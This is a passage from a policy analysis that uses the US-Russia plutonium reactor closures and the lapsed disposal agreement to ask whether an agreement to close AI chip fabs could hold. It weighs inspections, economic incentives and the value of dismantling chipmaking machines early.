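ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018) reports the State Department's position that neither country had broken the agreement. That position was defensible in April 2018 because Congress was still funding the fuel factory, but the government canceled the factory later that year.

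Russia's withdrawal took less than three weeks in October 2025. IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) records that the lower house approved it on 8 October and the upper house on 22 October. Putin signed the law on 27 October. Vyacheslav Nikonov, a senior member of parliament, told reporters that Russia could reconsider if the Americans "behave well", according to The Moscow Times (2025).

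The agreement may never have been in force. NTI says it took effect in 2011, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) points out that Russia never officially published the law that ratified it. In any case, Russia disposed of none of its 34 tons under the agreement.

The reactors, however, are still closed. The two agreements probably fared differently because of the work each required, not how they were drafted. A closed reactor stays closed if nobody does anything, whereas getting rid of 34 tons of plutonium requires factories, money and decades of work. Each government could also cite the other's delays in disposal as a reason for its own.

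Russia also had practical reasons to keep dismantling its plutonium industry. NTI reports that Rosatom wanted to get rid of the old plants because they were deteriorating and the federal budget covered only about a third of their upkeep. The plants that had separated plutonium from the last reactors' fuel received their final batches in 2008 and 2012, so a restarted reactor would now have nowhere ready to send its fuel. The metal works at Seversk, which had made weapon parts, closed in 2017. In 2020 the government planned to spend about $2.8 billion on such cleanup over the next seven years.

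Most importantly, neither side wants the plutonium. IPFM thinks Putin's 2016 pledge to keep Russia's 34 tons out of weapons still stands, because the 2025 law did not cancel it. Keeping the pledge requires no work from Russia, unlike the part of the bargain it dropped.

According to IPFM's latest estimate, the 1997 agreement apparently remained in force at the start of 2025, but American inspections are unlikely to be taking place. If there are none, the reactors have stayed closed without regular visits, and inspections explain less of the success than a supporter of fab closure might hope.

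Like the reactors, a closed fab would stay closed if nobody acted. But its owner would lose money every month, whereas Rosatom saved money by closing its last reactor. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The owners, their workers and their governments' finance ministries would have reason to ask each year whether the closure was still necessary. A gap in inspections would also matter much sooner, since a fab with its machines in place could produce new chips within about six months.

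Governments that want a lasting closure should therefore remove or destroy the chipmaking machines early, while they still agree. In Russia, years of cleanup had made a restart impractical before relations with the United States collapsed. If the parties to a fab agreement only sealed the machines, the agreement would always depend on their good relations.

### Could states come to want closure?

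The premise about willingness is only that the states concerned could come to want closure, and nothing in the record rules that out. Mikhailov's remark shows how quickly a policy that seemed impossible can become ordinary. A disaster that people clearly traced to AI might change minds in Washington and Beijing faster than any treaty proposal.

The reactor case gives very little reason to think that states with fabs would agree to close them. Russia and the United States had lost interest in new plutonium before they agreed to stop making it, and money then removed most of the remaining obstacles. Interest in AI chips is at a record high and still growing, the two most important governments see themselves as competitors, and the fabs' owners have far more to lose than Minatom did. As of late 2026, no government with leading-edge fabs is known to want to close them. Evidence that this could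 change would have to come from outside the reactor case, such as new facts about the danger or a government that begins to cut back on its own.
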